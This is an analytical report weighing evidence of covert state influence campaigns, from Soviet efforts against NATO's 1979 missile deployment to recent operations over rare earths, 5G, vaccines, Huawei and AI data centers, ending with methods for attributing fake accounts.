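On December 12, 1979, NATO made its "dual-track" decision to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, gives the planned number of missiles as 572. The Soviet Union was already deploying a new missile, the SS-20.

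Soviet preparations began before NATO decided to deploy the missiles. Early in 1979 the World Peace Council met in East Berlin and set up a committee to plan an international mass campaign. Before NATO's December meeting, KGB officers in Denmark received a message that they should assume NATO would decide to deploy, and that "a campaign must be conducted" to prevent deployment. Because this instruction was sent to an intelligence station before the decision, it is very strong evidence that the Soviet Union tried to influence the outcome.

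The Soviet bloc was selective about which protesters it helped. In August 1979 the Warsaw Pact countries closed their borders to a "Peace Caravan" that criticized both alliances. Soon afterward they admitted a relay organized by the Dutch communists' committee, which criticized only NATO.

In West Germany, the Communist Party worked through a front group, the German Peace Union. The Union controlled the group that invited about 800 people, including politicians from non-communist parties, trade unionists and churchgoers, to a meeting in Krefeld in November 1980. They passed the Krefeld Appeal, which called on the government to withdraw its consent to the new missiles and asked nothing of the Soviet Union. By August 1981, the organizers claimed that the appeal had about a million signatures.

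Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers formed in 1981, hid its backers better. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that his service had helped to finance the group through one of its organizers, the West German academic Gerhard Kade. This funding does not mean that East Germany controlled the generals. Gert Bastian, the best known of them in Germany, had left the army in a dispute over the missiles. Nehring and Ziemann count him among the Green politicians who resisted the Communist Party's attempts to co-opt them, although he also defended working with communists.

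The clearest case of Communist direction was in Belgium. The Belgian Communist Party gave instructions and money to two peace organizations, each of which had a leader who sat on both the party's central committee and the World Peace Council's presidium.

Nobody has established what the missile campaign cost. *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982), an American policy paper that attributed the change in European opinion "in great part" to Soviet propaganda, cites an intelligence estimate of $3.3 billion a year for all Soviet propaganda. The estimate doesn't show how much of that went to the missile campaign.

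The protests reached a first peak in the autumn of 1981. NATO's committee estimated the crowd in Bonn on October 10 at 240,000, and Nehring and Ziemann at about 300,000. Almost 700 groups supported the demonstration, most of them without links to the Communist Party. The committee described the communists in Bonn as a small but very active group that took on organizing work, and it advised member governments that that autumn's mass demonstrations "may certainly not simply be called Communist directed or controlled".

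Two details in the committee's own account support that advice. A peace forum held by young communists in Montreal in October 1981 drew far fewer people than a protest by non-communists on the same day. And TASS issued 40 statements on the peace movement in the ten days up to October 27, when a Soviet submarine ran aground on the Swedish coast, but only four in the next ten days. Moscow could evidently reduce its own output at will, but it had no such control over the marchers, 300,000 of whom turned out in Amsterdam on November 21.

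### A newspaper appeal in Denmark

The best-known individual case involves the Danish writer and translator Arne Herløv Petersen. For several years, Petersen had been meeting Vladimir Merkulov, a KGB officer and second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen. According to NATO's committee, the two men arranged for two newspapers to publish an appeal in 1981, around the time of a peace conference in Aalborg. The appeal, signed by authors and artists, asked the Danish government and parliament to support a nuclear-free zone in the Nordic countries. Merkulov paid part of the costs and later gave Petersen considerable gifts. Petersen denied being a Soviet agent.

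The Soviet Union had a clear motive. Denmark and Norway already kept nuclear weapons off their soil in peacetime, and a formal nuclear-free zone would have made it harder for NATO to bring them in during a crisis. There is also little doubt that the activity took place, since the appeal appeared in print.

A KGB officer helped arrange and pay for the appeal for a Nordic nuclear-free zone, but Finland's president Urho Kekkonen had proposed such a zone more than a decade earlier.

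The evidence of Soviet direction is much stronger for Petersen than for the people who signed the appeal. Vestergaard (1994), in *Påvirkningsagenter* ("agents of influence"), summarizes the Danish Justice Ministry's account without naming Petersen. The ministry concluded that Soviet agents had repeatedly used him, or tried to, as an intermediary to influence opinion, including as an author of articles and readers' letters. It also said that he had given the North Korean embassy Soviet material, falsely claiming that an American journalist had written it, to increase tension between North Korea and China. If that is accurate, he was carrying out tasks for the Soviets. The signers knew nothing of the appeal's background, and nobody has suggested that Moscow told them to sign.

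The appeal must have reached many people, since it ran in two newspapers under the names of real Danes. The fake accounts that OpenAI found in 2026 had neither newspaper publication nor real people's names behind them. There is no evidence that the appeal changed any policy. A Danish commission of inquiry later examined the records of the security service, PET, and warned in *Politiets efterretningsvirksomhed på det politiske område 1945-1989* against far-reaching conclusions about what Soviet influence had achieved. It often could not tell whether someone's statements came from the KGB or whether the KGB had talked to a person who already held those views. Some PET officers in the early 1980s believed that Moscow had some influence on the Social Democrats, but the commission thought the party's policy owed more to factors such as talks with its sister parties and fear of a war between the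 two alliances.

The justice minister dropped the case against Petersen in 1982, partly because of how Danish law worked. Vestergaard explains that the relevant clause punished people who supplied information to a foreign intelligence service, but not those who spread what the service supplied to them, even for money. In 1952 the Danish parliament had considered a clause to punish anyone who published political material with undisclosed foreign funding, which is close to the purpose of FARA in the United States. A parliamentary committee unanimously deleted the proposal because it doubted that it would work. The decision to drop the case therefore does not show whether Petersen worked for the KGB.

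Vestergaard describes another Danish case that shows how easily such evidence can mislead. KGB officers gave a well-known photographer 10,000 kroner to send his book of pictures from America to a list of prominent people. By his own account, he never sent the book to anyone on the list. He gave the money to causes he believed in. An investigator who found only the payment would have taken him for an agent.

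In the other case, the tabloid Ekstra Bladet accused a newspaper's foreign editor in the early 1990s of being a paid agent of influence. Its main source was the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky. The editor had sometimes criticized the Soviet Union in his articles, but the tabloid explained this as a way to make him more credible. By that reasoning, nothing he wrote could have counted as evidence against the accusation. He denied the charge and sued.

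### The historians' dispute

Gerhard Wettig, a German specialist in Soviet foreign policy, has made the strongest case that Moscow steered the West German movement. Using Soviet archives, he argues that the protests resulted from a campaign that followed instructions from the Kremlin. He writes that the Soviet party gave "precise instructions" to representatives of the German Peace Union, and that Josef Weber, a central figure behind the Krefeld Appeal, "probably had a direct line to Moscow".

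Nehring and Ziemann accept the archival findings, which they call unrivalled, but reject what Wettig infers from them. Their first objection is that the movement had already gained momentum by the mid-1970s, partly through protests against nuclear power stations. The Protestant group Living Without Armaments began work in 1976, after a world congress of churches in Nairobi, and in 1978 it invited West Germans to pledge to live without the protection of weapons. About 25,000 had done so by 1983.

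Nehring and Ziemann also point out that the Soviet Union and East Germany had tried to undermine West German democracy since its foundation. For most of that time, peace campaigners kept their distance from communists, but in the 1980s many stopped doing so. The effort to undermine democracy was constant, so it cannot explain this change. Nehring and Ziemann look for the explanation in West Germany itself, where many people had lost faith in the government's promise of security and wanted a more direct democracy.

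The protesters had many motives. Trade unionists thought the arms race wasted money that poor countries needed. Christians objected to violence as such, and feminists saw the missiles as a product of male aggression. Some of the protesters' best material came from Washington. Alexander Haig told a Senate committee in 1981, before becoming secretary of state, that "there are more important things than living in peace", and a Green group in West Berlin turned the sentence around to advertise a demonstration against him. Even officers who supported deployment shared some of the protesters' fear. General Wolfgang Altenburg, later the head of the West German armed forces, said in 1981 that the subject often made him feel sick and depressed.

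Some of the most prominent activists also did things a Soviet controller would not have wanted. In May 1983, Petra Kelly and other Green members of parliament went to East Berlin and unfurled banners calling for disarmament in both East and West. The police confiscated the banners and sent the group back.

All this counts heavily against remote control, but less against a more modest version of Wettig's claim. A small group can have a lot of influence if it books the halls and drafts the text. The NATO committee thought that the communists' organizing skill and foreign contacts gave them a disproportionate role, and the one-sided wording of the Krefeld Appeal suggests the same. Nehring and Ziemann themselves report that most of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament refused to seek contact with independent peace groups in Eastern Europe, and they attribute this to communists and traditional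 Marxists in its ranks. The NATO committee had classified the same campaign as neither communist nor a front, so a minority can evidently change what an organization does without controlling it.

Studies of the West German movement suggest that this influence was limited. Wilfried von Bredow and Rudolf Brocke, who interviewed many activists, concluded in 1987 that communist political influence was undeniable but far too weak to amount to control. Udo Baron later found that the Communist Party could not force its policies on the movement. Thomas Rid takes the Soviet and East German operations seriously and describes them in detail in *Active Measures* (2020), a history of disinformation. But he also argues that such operations usually exploit existing divisions, and that even the people who run them can rarely measure their effect.

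Intelligence service files are not conclusive, because officers had reasons to exaggerate their successes. One KGB officer claimed to have recruited a leading Danish Social Democrat, but the Danish commission, which had full access to PET's archive, could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Nehring and Ziemann similarly criticize Wettig, arguing that histories like his tend to repeat the Kremlin's own view of its importance.

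Russia's invasion of Ukraine has reopened the argument. *Conflicting Worldviews* (Schulze Wessel, 2024) connects Germany's recent failure to face facts about Russia with a similar denial of reality in the late 1970s. It describes the missile debate as a contest between containment and appeasement. This is a criticism of the protesters' judgment, and they could have been badly wrong about the Soviet Union without taking instructions from it.

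### What the missile campaign achieved

The Soviet Union tried to stop the missiles and penetrated parts of the peace movement, to different depths in different countries, but it failed to prevent deployment. In March 1983 West Germans gave a solid majority to the Christian Democrats, the firmest supporters of deployment. That autumn more than a million people across the country protested against the missiles, according to Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*. The first missiles arrived anyway, and Wettig agrees that the Soviet campaign failed in its purpose.

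The campaigns may have had some smaller effects. The Dutch government expressed reservations when NATO took its decision in 1979, and the Dutch communists celebrated this as proof of their success. But the churches had also been pressing the government in that direction, and their influence cannot be separated from that of the communists.

The 1987 treaty that removed the missiles also required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20s, so counting it as a delayed Soviet victory would also be a mistake. Many of the protesters had asked for the SS-20s to go too, but the campaigns Moscow favored had not.

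### The American freeze

The American movement grew out of a 1980 proposal by Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, who called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification on both sides. Soviet leaders had reason to like the idea because a freeze would have blocked the new missiles in Europe, but the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programs too. By 1982 voters in several states were deciding on freeze resolutions.

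In October 1982 Reagan told veterans in Ohio that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the nuclear freeze movement and were manipulating many sincere supporters. At a press conference on November 11 he said that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement and keep it going. When reporters asked for evidence, the White House cited State Department papers and several magazine articles, including one from *Reader's Digest*.

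The House Intelligence Committee had questioned CIA and FBI officials about Soviet active measures that July. It published the hearings in December, and its chairman, Edward Boland, said they contained no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. Reagan's supporters could discount Boland's opinion because he was a Democrat, but the FBI was harder to dismiss because it was part of Reagan's own administration. In a report that became public in March 1983, the bureau described persistent attempts by Soviet officials and the American Communist Party to influence the movement, but it did not believe the Soviets had gained a dominant role in it or directly controlled it.

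Reagan was therefore right that the Soviets were active, but the two reviews rejected his further claim about who was running the movement. He had also said that most supporters were honest. This made his accusation sound moderate but did little to help them, because supporters cannot easily prove that nobody is manipulating them.

The nuclear freeze movement survived the accusation. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one later that year, and the freeze never became American policy.

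### Missile defense

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to research ways of shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The Soviet leadership badly wanted to stop it. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev turned down sweeping cuts in nuclear weapons because Reagan would not confine the program to the laboratory.

Much of the Soviet campaign was public. Within weeks of Reagan's speech proposing a missile defense program, a large group of Soviet scientists signed an open letter against it. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov soon led a committee that argued against the program to colleagues abroad. Some of the letter's signers had worked on Soviet weapons, but they used their own names, so Western readers could discount the letter as they saw fit.

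American physicists had their own objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Thousands pledged to refuse money from the program, and in 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that laser and particle-beam weapons needed at least another decade of research before anyone could make an informed decision about them. Soviet scientists agreed with the panel's conclusions, but its calculations did not depend on their agreement.

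Contact between the two groups could also change opinion in Moscow. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that American scientists helped persuade the Soviet leadership to respond to the program with restraint instead of building a similar system. An investigator who saw only a list of meetings between American critics and Soviet officials could easily have concluded that the officials were influencing the critics.

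### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities and forests burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cause severe cold and ruin harvests. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had created the story to stop the Pershing missiles. According to his account in Earley's *Comrade J* (2008), Soviet scientists produced a false report on the climatic effects of nuclear war, and the KGB passed its contents to peace groups and to *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal.

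*Ambio* did publish the first major article on the subject, in 1982. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist who already studied smoke from burning vegetation, wrote it with the American chemist John Birks after the journal asked for a contribution to a special issue on nuclear war. They set out their assumptions about how much forest would burn and how much smoke would rise, so other scientists could check the result. Nobody has shown that the result depends on anything the KGB supplied.

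Five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, gave the theory of nuclear winter its name. They had experience with models of volcanic dust and of dust storms on Mars. Sagan announced their findings at the end of October 1983, and the full paper appeared in *Science* that December, after the first missiles had reached Europe. This would have been very late for an operation meant to prevent the deployment. Other researchers repeated the work with better climate models, and some found much milder cooling. They argued about soot and rainfall, which do not depend on who first raised the question.

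Tretyakov would quite likely have told this story even if it were false, because intelligence services take credit for events they did not cause, and a young officer may believe such boasts. If the story were true, there should be evidence besides his memory, such as the false report itself or a Soviet number that the Western calculations relied on. No such evidence has come to light, so his account is weak support for a very large claim.

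The smaller claim that Soviet officials promoted the nuclear winter theory once American scientists had published it is much easier to believe, because they had good reason to do so. Leon Gouré's 1985 study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, describes the Soviets amplifying an idea that had come from the West, even though Gouré was a critic of Soviet propaganda.

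## Covert campaigns in other technology disputes

Since the Cold War, Russia, China and the United States have all tried to turn people abroad against a rival's technology. Fake accounts have also promoted Chinese technology, though it is less clear who ran them. Investigators have documented eight such cases between 2015 and 2025 well enough to compare them. In five, the people responsible hid their identities. The other three were mostly the work of state media and diplomats, whose audiences could find out who was speaking.

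### Rare earths

The closest precedent for the data center posts is the 2022 campaign against Lynas, the Australian mining company. Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of metals, for electric cars and missile guidance systems. China produced about 60 percent of the world's rare earths in 2021, and Lynas was the only significant producer elsewhere. The Pentagon was helping Lynas set up a processing plant in Texas.

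Zhang (2022) described the campaign in *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that Australia's defence department helps to fund. The American security company Mandiant found the campaign at the same time. Both linked its accounts to Dragonbridge, a network of thousands of fake accounts that they had followed since 2019. According to Zhang, the network had never before attacked a company for strategic reasons.

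Some of the accounts posed as worried Texans on Twitter and in a public Facebook group called "STOP LYNAS!", where they got little response, according to SecurityWeek. Others warned investors off Lynas shares or called for a boycott. The accounts also drew on statements by real people, including American politicians of both parties who had criticized President Biden's use of emergency powers to speed up mining.

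The operators used an existing grievance. In 2019 Malaysians protested about health and environmental risks from Lynas's refinery in their country, although Zhang notes that later reviews found that it complied with the rules. In 2022 the fake accounts put a photograph of those protests next to a picture of a child near an unrelated mine in Guatemala. One account invited people to a protest scheduled for three years earlier.

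Much of the work was this careless. Accounts replied to every tweet with the hashtag #Lynas, and sometimes pestered the environmental writer Mark Lynas, who has no connection to the company. Many of the accounts had English-sounding names followed by random characters, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining*. Zhang found one post with 126 likes but could not tell whether real people had liked it. McGee (2022) reported in *Chinese bots spread disinformation about Canadian (And Australian) rare earth companies* that the head of Appia, a Canadian mining company the network also attacked, had not noticed the posts until Mandiant told him.

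Lynas said in 2025 that it might not build the Texas plant. The problems it cited were wastewater permits and the lack of a settled deal with the Pentagon, so the stalled plant doesn't show that the fake Texans had any effect.

Journalists made Mandiant's finding sound firmer than it was. Mandiant wrote, in a text that HSToday reposted, that the network promoted narratives "in support of the political interests" of China. McGee called the campaigns "Chinese government-funded". Industrial Cyber called the operators hackers in its headline, *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*, though they had only posted on social media. The journalists were probably right that the state was involved, since in 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, linked the wider network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

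### How well the comparison with AI holds

OpenAI's rare earths comparison applied to the network that spread false claims about ChatGPT users' data, not to the accounts that wrote about data centers. OpenAI argued that in both cases fake accounts attacked private companies in an industry Beijing considered vital. China's 2021 five-year plan named high-end rare earth materials as a priority, and in October 2025 the Communist Party's leaders called for faster AI innovation in the next plan. OpenAI also found the timing notable because the posts followed that Party meeting and came as President Trump announced an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

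The two campaigns look alike in their methods and in how few people noticed them, but China's position in the two industries was different. In rare earths, it was defending its dominance against newcomers, and every foreign plant that failed to open helped preserve that dominance. OpenAI concedes that the United States leads in AI. Scaring people away from ChatGPT might have slowed one American company, but many of those users would presumably have switched to another American chatbot.

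The timing is also much weaker evidence in the AI case. Dragonbridge accounts began attacking Appia after it announced a discovery in Saskatchewan on June 1, 2022, and the American company USA Rare Earth after it announced a plant in Oklahoma on June 9. Few people follow Canadian drilling results, so a sudden burst of concern about them is hard to explain innocently. But almost anything posted in late 2025 would have appeared around the same time as some news about tariffs or Chinese industrial policy. And the five-year plans name so many industries that an attack on a large foreign technology company will usually involve one of them.

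OpenAI also knew less about the operators than Zhang, who could point to profile pictures that Dragonbridge had used before and to the accounts' earlier posts on the network's other usual subjects. OpenAI noticed that one account had images in common with an earlier Chinese operation, but said this was not enough to establish a connection.

The data center accounts are a better match for the Lynas campaign. In both cases, people posing as Americans took up an existing complaint by real residents about a kind of building. The Lynas accounts named a company and a planned plant and called for protests against it, whereas the data center posts that OpenAI described were about electricity prices in general. The rare earths case makes it more believable that Chinese operators would post about data centers, but it also suggests that such posts would achieve very little.

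### Pipelines and fracking

In March 2018 the Republican staff of the House Science Committee published a report called *Russian Attempts to Influence U.S. Domestic Energy Markets by Exploiting Social Media*. It drew on posts by the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company that paid people to pose as Americans online. The staff counted 9,097 posts about energy between 2015 and 2017, including some against the Dakota Access oil pipeline.

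There is little doubt that the posts came from the agency. The social media companies themselves had identified the accounts, and two weeks before the report came out, American prosecutors had charged the agency with interfering in the 2016 election.

The staff argued, less convincingly, that Russia wanted to hold back American oil and gas because it sells the same products. Russia did have that interest, but only about 4 percent of the agency's tweets were about energy, and the agency ran accounts on both sides of many American disputes. That looks more like an effort to make Americans quarrel than a plan to protect Russian gas exports. The committee's senior Democrat, Eddie Bernice Johnson, took a similar view in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Response to Majority Staff Report*, saying it had become apparent that the Russians were trying to interfere "across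 our society".

Nobody has shown that the posts changed energy policy. The Standing Rock Sioux, who led the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline, feared for their water supply independently of anything posted from St. Petersburg. The pipeline opened in June 2017, and American oil and gas production soon reached record levels.

Russia also campaigned openly against fracking. American intelligence agencies reported in January 2017 that RT, the Russian state television network, had broadcast anti-fracking programs. The agencies suggested that the Kremlin was worried about the profits of Gazprom, the state gas company.

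### Russian state media on crops and phones

Shawn Dorius and Carolyn Lawrence-Dill of Iowa State University studied how seven news sites covered genetically modified organisms (GMOs). RT published 34 percent of the articles, Sputnik 19 percent, Fox News 15 percent and MSNBC less than 1 percent, The Scientist reported. RT often mentioned GMOs in stories about something else, and suggested in one headline that modified mosquitoes might have caused the Zika outbreak. Dorius said that turning Americans against GMOs would hurt an American industry and could help Russia.

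These figures show that the Russian outlets paid the subject unusual attention, but not why. The Counter reasonably asked what separates an influence campaign from "a series of mentions in a couple hundred articles". Dorius told Gizmodo that the researchers had not been in touch with RT or Sputnik, so they had no evidence of instructions to the editors. An anti-GMO website complained that the National Corn Growers Association partly funded the researchers' laboratory, which is a reason to check their counts but does not make them wrong.

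Russia also banned growing GMO crops in 2016. RT was therefore telling Americans roughly what the Russian government told Russians, so its articles may have reflected official opinion as much as a plan to damage American farming.

RT warned American viewers about 5G while the Russian government was pushing to launch it at home. American companies began to build 5G, a fast mobile network, in 2018 and 2019. According to a New York Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald in May 2019, RT America, the network's American channel, had broadcast one program about the health dangers of 5G in 2018 and seven by mid-April 2019. It linked 5G signals to brain cancer, infertility and autism, without scientific support. In February 2019, President Putin had told officials to get on with launching 5G in Russia.

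This is the same kind of asymmetry that Lyman found in Chinese coverage of data centers, and it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from it. RT's head of communications said that the American channel covered American concerns, not the rollout in Russia. That explanation is convenient for RT, but a local channel would indeed focus on local concerns. RT also did not need to invent the concerns. It interviewed activists who had campaigned against mobile phones and power lines for decades, some of whom may not have known who owned the channel.

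John Kelly, then the head of Graphika, said the effort was having "a real impact", but the article gives no measurement to support this. Hundreds of blogs had picked up RT's warnings, which is evidence of reach, but American companies went on to build their 5G networks.

### The Pentagon and China's vaccine

The covert campaign whose sponsor is best documented was run by the American military. From the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, the military used fake accounts to discredit Chinese medical aid, above all Sinovac's Covid-19 vaccine. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation published by TimesLIVE, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and military contractors.

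The campaign began in the Philippines, where President Rodrigo Duterte was asking China for early access to its vaccine. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Most were created in the summer of 2020 and used fake Filipino identities. Their posts, in Tagalog, urged readers not to trust the vaccine because it came from China, as the virus had. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts claimed that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin, which many Muslims consider forbidden. Sinovac said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs.

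Soldiers and contractors ran the accounts from an air force base in Tampa, Florida. Investigators at X used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to the military's Central Command and its contractors. Facebook's staff had also easily spotted fake accounts and complained to the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. Pentagon auditors later blamed the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from.

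One officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." Another said the United States had done badly at sharing its own vaccines, so all it could do was attack China's. At least six senior State Department officials had objected, but a secret 2019 order let commanders go ahead without the diplomats' approval. The White House ordered the military to stop its anti-vaccine messages in the spring of 2021.

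In 2024 the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had spread propaganda against the Sinovac vaccine, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). Outside researchers rarely get this kind of confirmation. A group at Stanford University had flagged some of the same accounts as pro-Western in 2022, but it was insiders who revealed the order to run the campaign, its purpose and the dispute with diplomats.

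Even so, nobody knows what effect the campaign had. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but TimesLIVE reports that Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the 114 million people in the Philippines were fully vaccinated. A scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had already left many Filipinos suspicious of vaccination, and rich countries had bought much of the world's Covid-19 vaccine supply. The posts may well have led to deaths, particularly since people were about to decide for themselves whether to get vaccinated. But the vaccination figures are not enough to establish the posts' effect, because the dengue scare and the shortage could also have kept vaccination low.

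After reports in January 2021 that a Chinese vaccine worked poorly, Dragonbridge began posting videos that questioned the safety of the American-made Pfizer vaccine, according to Graphika's *Spamouflage Breakout*.

### Campaigns for Chinese technology

In June 2020 Belgium's National Security Council decided to limit "high-risk" suppliers in the country's 5G network, which threatened the Chinese company Huawei. Later that year at least 14 Twitter accounts began to criticize the decision. Their profiles described telecommunications experts, writers and scholars, but the profile pictures were computer-generated. The director of Transparency International's European Union office noticed the campaign in December 2020 after looking into an advertisement by a Huawei executive. Graphika published its investigation in January 2021.

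Two of the articles that the accounts shared were labeled sponsored content, so somebody was paying for publicity. One article also appeared on four websites under different authors' names. Huawei's staff did the most to spread the accounts' posts. One executive shared 60 of them in December, and the company's European account shared 47, according to Global Voices' *Research firm uncovers a pro-Huawei influence campaign against Belgian 5G policy* (2021).

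Graphika's *Fake Cluster Boosts Huawei* (2021) does not attribute the accounts to Huawei, because the investigators lacked the evidence to prove who operated or sponsored them. A public relations agency might have run them with or without the company's knowledge, and Huawei announced an internal inquiry. Proof that Huawei was responsible would not have shown that the Chinese state was involved. Apart from the executives, most of the accounts that shared the posts were bots with no followers. Belgium wrote its restrictions into law in 2022.

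A separate Huawei case involves suspected bribery rather than fake accounts. In March 2025 Belgian authorities charged five people in an investigation into whether members of the European Parliament were bribed, partly in connection with a 2021 letter about 5G policy. An arrest warrant alleges that one member received €15,000 for leading the effort, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Huawei bosses likely knew of alleged EU bribes, say Belgians*. *MEPs who signed Huawei-linked 5G letter deny payments* (Genovese, 2025) reports that five members who signed the letter denied having been paid. The accusations are unproven, but if they are true, investigators who studied only Twitter in 2021 would have found 14 unimportant accounts and missed an attempt to buy legislators' support.

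"Shadow Play" is the only covert campaign here that may have attracted a large audience. ASPI, which named the campaign, describes it in *Shadow Play* (2023) as a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that published more than 4,500 videos from mid-2022. The videos used artificial voices to claim that China was winning the technology war with the United States, praise Huawei and attack Apple. The channels had just under 120 million views, or roughly 26,000 per video, and 730,000 subscribers.

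ASPI saw signs of real viewers in the comments but could not tell whether someone had inflated those numbers. It thought the operator spoke Mandarin and might be a company with some state direction, funding or encouragement, but it found no close match with any known state operation. The motive may also have been commercial, since one channel took money from American and Canadian companies, and videos about Chinese triumphs can attract viewers and advertising without help from Beijing. YouTube removed 19 of the channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behavior and nine for spam.

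The Chinese company DeepSeek released a new AI model on January 20, 2025. A week later, its free app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store, investors sold American technology shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in value in a day. Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had promoted the model in the preceding days as a challenge to American dominance. This was mostly open publicity of the kind any government gives a national success. Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* mentions only one item that may have been covert, a video from a YouTube channel that behaved like those in Shadow Play.

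Graphika did not show that the publicity caused the stock market fall, although the headline mentions them together. Investors could try the model themselves, and they had an obvious reason to worry if a company could build one so cheaply.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Method | Sponsor, and the evidence | Known size | What it built on | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US energy, 2015–17 | Covert: fake Americans | Internet Research Agency, Russia; platform records | 9,097 posts | Disputes over pipelines and climate | None shown |
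| GMO crops, to 2018 | Open: news articles | RT and Sputnik, under their own names | About 200 articles | Long-standing opposition | None shown |
| 5G in America, 2018–19 | Open: television | RT America, under its own name | 8 programs | Existing activists | An analyst asserted an impact without measuring it |
| Sinovac vaccine, 2020–21 | Covert: fake locals | US military; insiders, documents and an admission | At least 300 accounts in the Philippines | Distrust of China and of vaccines | Unknown |
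| Huawei in Belgium, 2020–21 | Covert: fake experts | Unknown; Huawei staff spread the posts | 14 accounts | Debate over 5G limits | None shown |
| Rare earths, 2022 | Covert: fake locals | Dragonbridge, China; account behavior | Thousands of accounts in the whole network | Malaysian protests of 2019 | None shown |
| Shadow Play, 2022–23 | Covert: YouTube channels | Unknown; probably a Mandarin speaker | 30 channels, 4,500 videos | US–China technology rivalry | Perhaps a large audience; no change of opinion shown |
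| DeepSeek, 2025 | Mostly open: diplomats and state media | Chinese officials, under their own names | Not published | Release of a new model | None shown |

A state or its proxy was probably behind six of the eight campaigns. Three of those six were covert, and each involved a different country. The sponsors of the other two campaigns, Huawei in Belgium and Shadow Play, are unknown.

All eight campaigns built on an existing argument, fear or event. The Pentagon came closest to creating a new dispute, because it began attacking the Chinese vaccine months before anyone in the Philippines could get it, but it still relied on older suspicions of China and of vaccination.

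Nobody has shown that any of the eight campaigns changed a policy or measurably shifted public opinion. For the Sinovac campaign, this is weak evidence of failure, because no one measured its effect at the time. There is better reason to think the Belgian and rare earths campaigns had little effect, since investigators looked for an audience and found hardly any.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only campaigns that somebody caught and chose to make public. Their discovery depended on luck and carelessness. An anti-corruption campaigner happened to look into an advertisement, and the Pentagon's contractor left traces that Facebook's staff could easily follow. A careful operator who paid two local organizers in cash would probably be missing from the sample. The sample may therefore make covert campaigns look clumsier and less effective than they generally are.

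The cases don't give a clean base rate either, meaning the share of all technology disputes in which a state secretly interferes. Calculating it would require knowing how many disputes had no foreign interference and how many had interference that nobody found. Journalists have little reason to report on disputes without interference, and they can't count undetected cases. Investigators might have published the same eight cases whether states had interfered in 10 out of 1,000 disputes or in 500. Researchers told Reuters in 2022 that operations against a single strategic industry were rare, according to *Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms*, but they too knew only about the operations they had seen.

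None of the eight campaigns involved people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The precedents are most useful for judging claims about data centers, because they show that foreign operators sometimes pose as worried neighbors of an industrial site. They also show that fake neighbors can appear where real ones are already protesting, so finding a few is weak evidence of who started the protest.

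## Tracing accounts to the people who run them

The content of a post seldom shows whether its writer lives in Virginia or works in an office in China, so investigators have to find out who operates the account. Their conclusion, called an attribution, is a reasoned judgment about who is behind an operation, with a stated level of confidence.

In 2026, three American companies published findings of this kind about data centers. OpenAI described ChatGPT users it had banned, X described accounts on its own platform, and Alethea, which sells "threat intelligence", described state media and social media accounts across many sites. Their findings overlap more than the headlines suggested.

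### Three kinds of evidence

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sort evidence of who runs an operation into technical, behavioral and contextual types. They wrote the paper for two research centers that advise NATO and EU countries, and Microsoft has since adopted a version of their framework.

Technical evidence consists of digital traces, such as the internet address someone logged in from, the email address behind an account, or the company that registered a website. It can tie an account to a place or a business. But operators can use a virtual private network (VPN) to make their traffic appear to come from another country.

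Behavioral evidence includes when accounts post, whom they repost, and whether twenty of them publish the same sentence within an hour. It can show that one team runs many accounts, but it is much less useful for identifying who employs the team.

Contextual evidence covers the language and content of the posts, the political events around them and who benefits. Pamment and Smith consider it the hardest kind to study, and they warn that an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's. China's interest in slower American AI development and a post's resemblance to a CGTN broadcast are both contextual evidence.

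Graphika's *The #Americans*, from October 2026, shows how these kinds of evidence work together. It examined accounts on X that posed as American voters before the midterm elections. Several had earlier attacked the Falun Gong spiritual movement and an exiled critic of Beijing, both regular targets of the Spamouflage network. The accounts mostly reposted one another, and their English contained full-width punctuation, which people produce when they type on a Chinese-language keyboard. Someone in Taipei or San Francisco might use such a keyboard too, so the punctuation alone would be weak evidence. Combined with the accounts' histories, it is good evidence of a link to Spamouflage.

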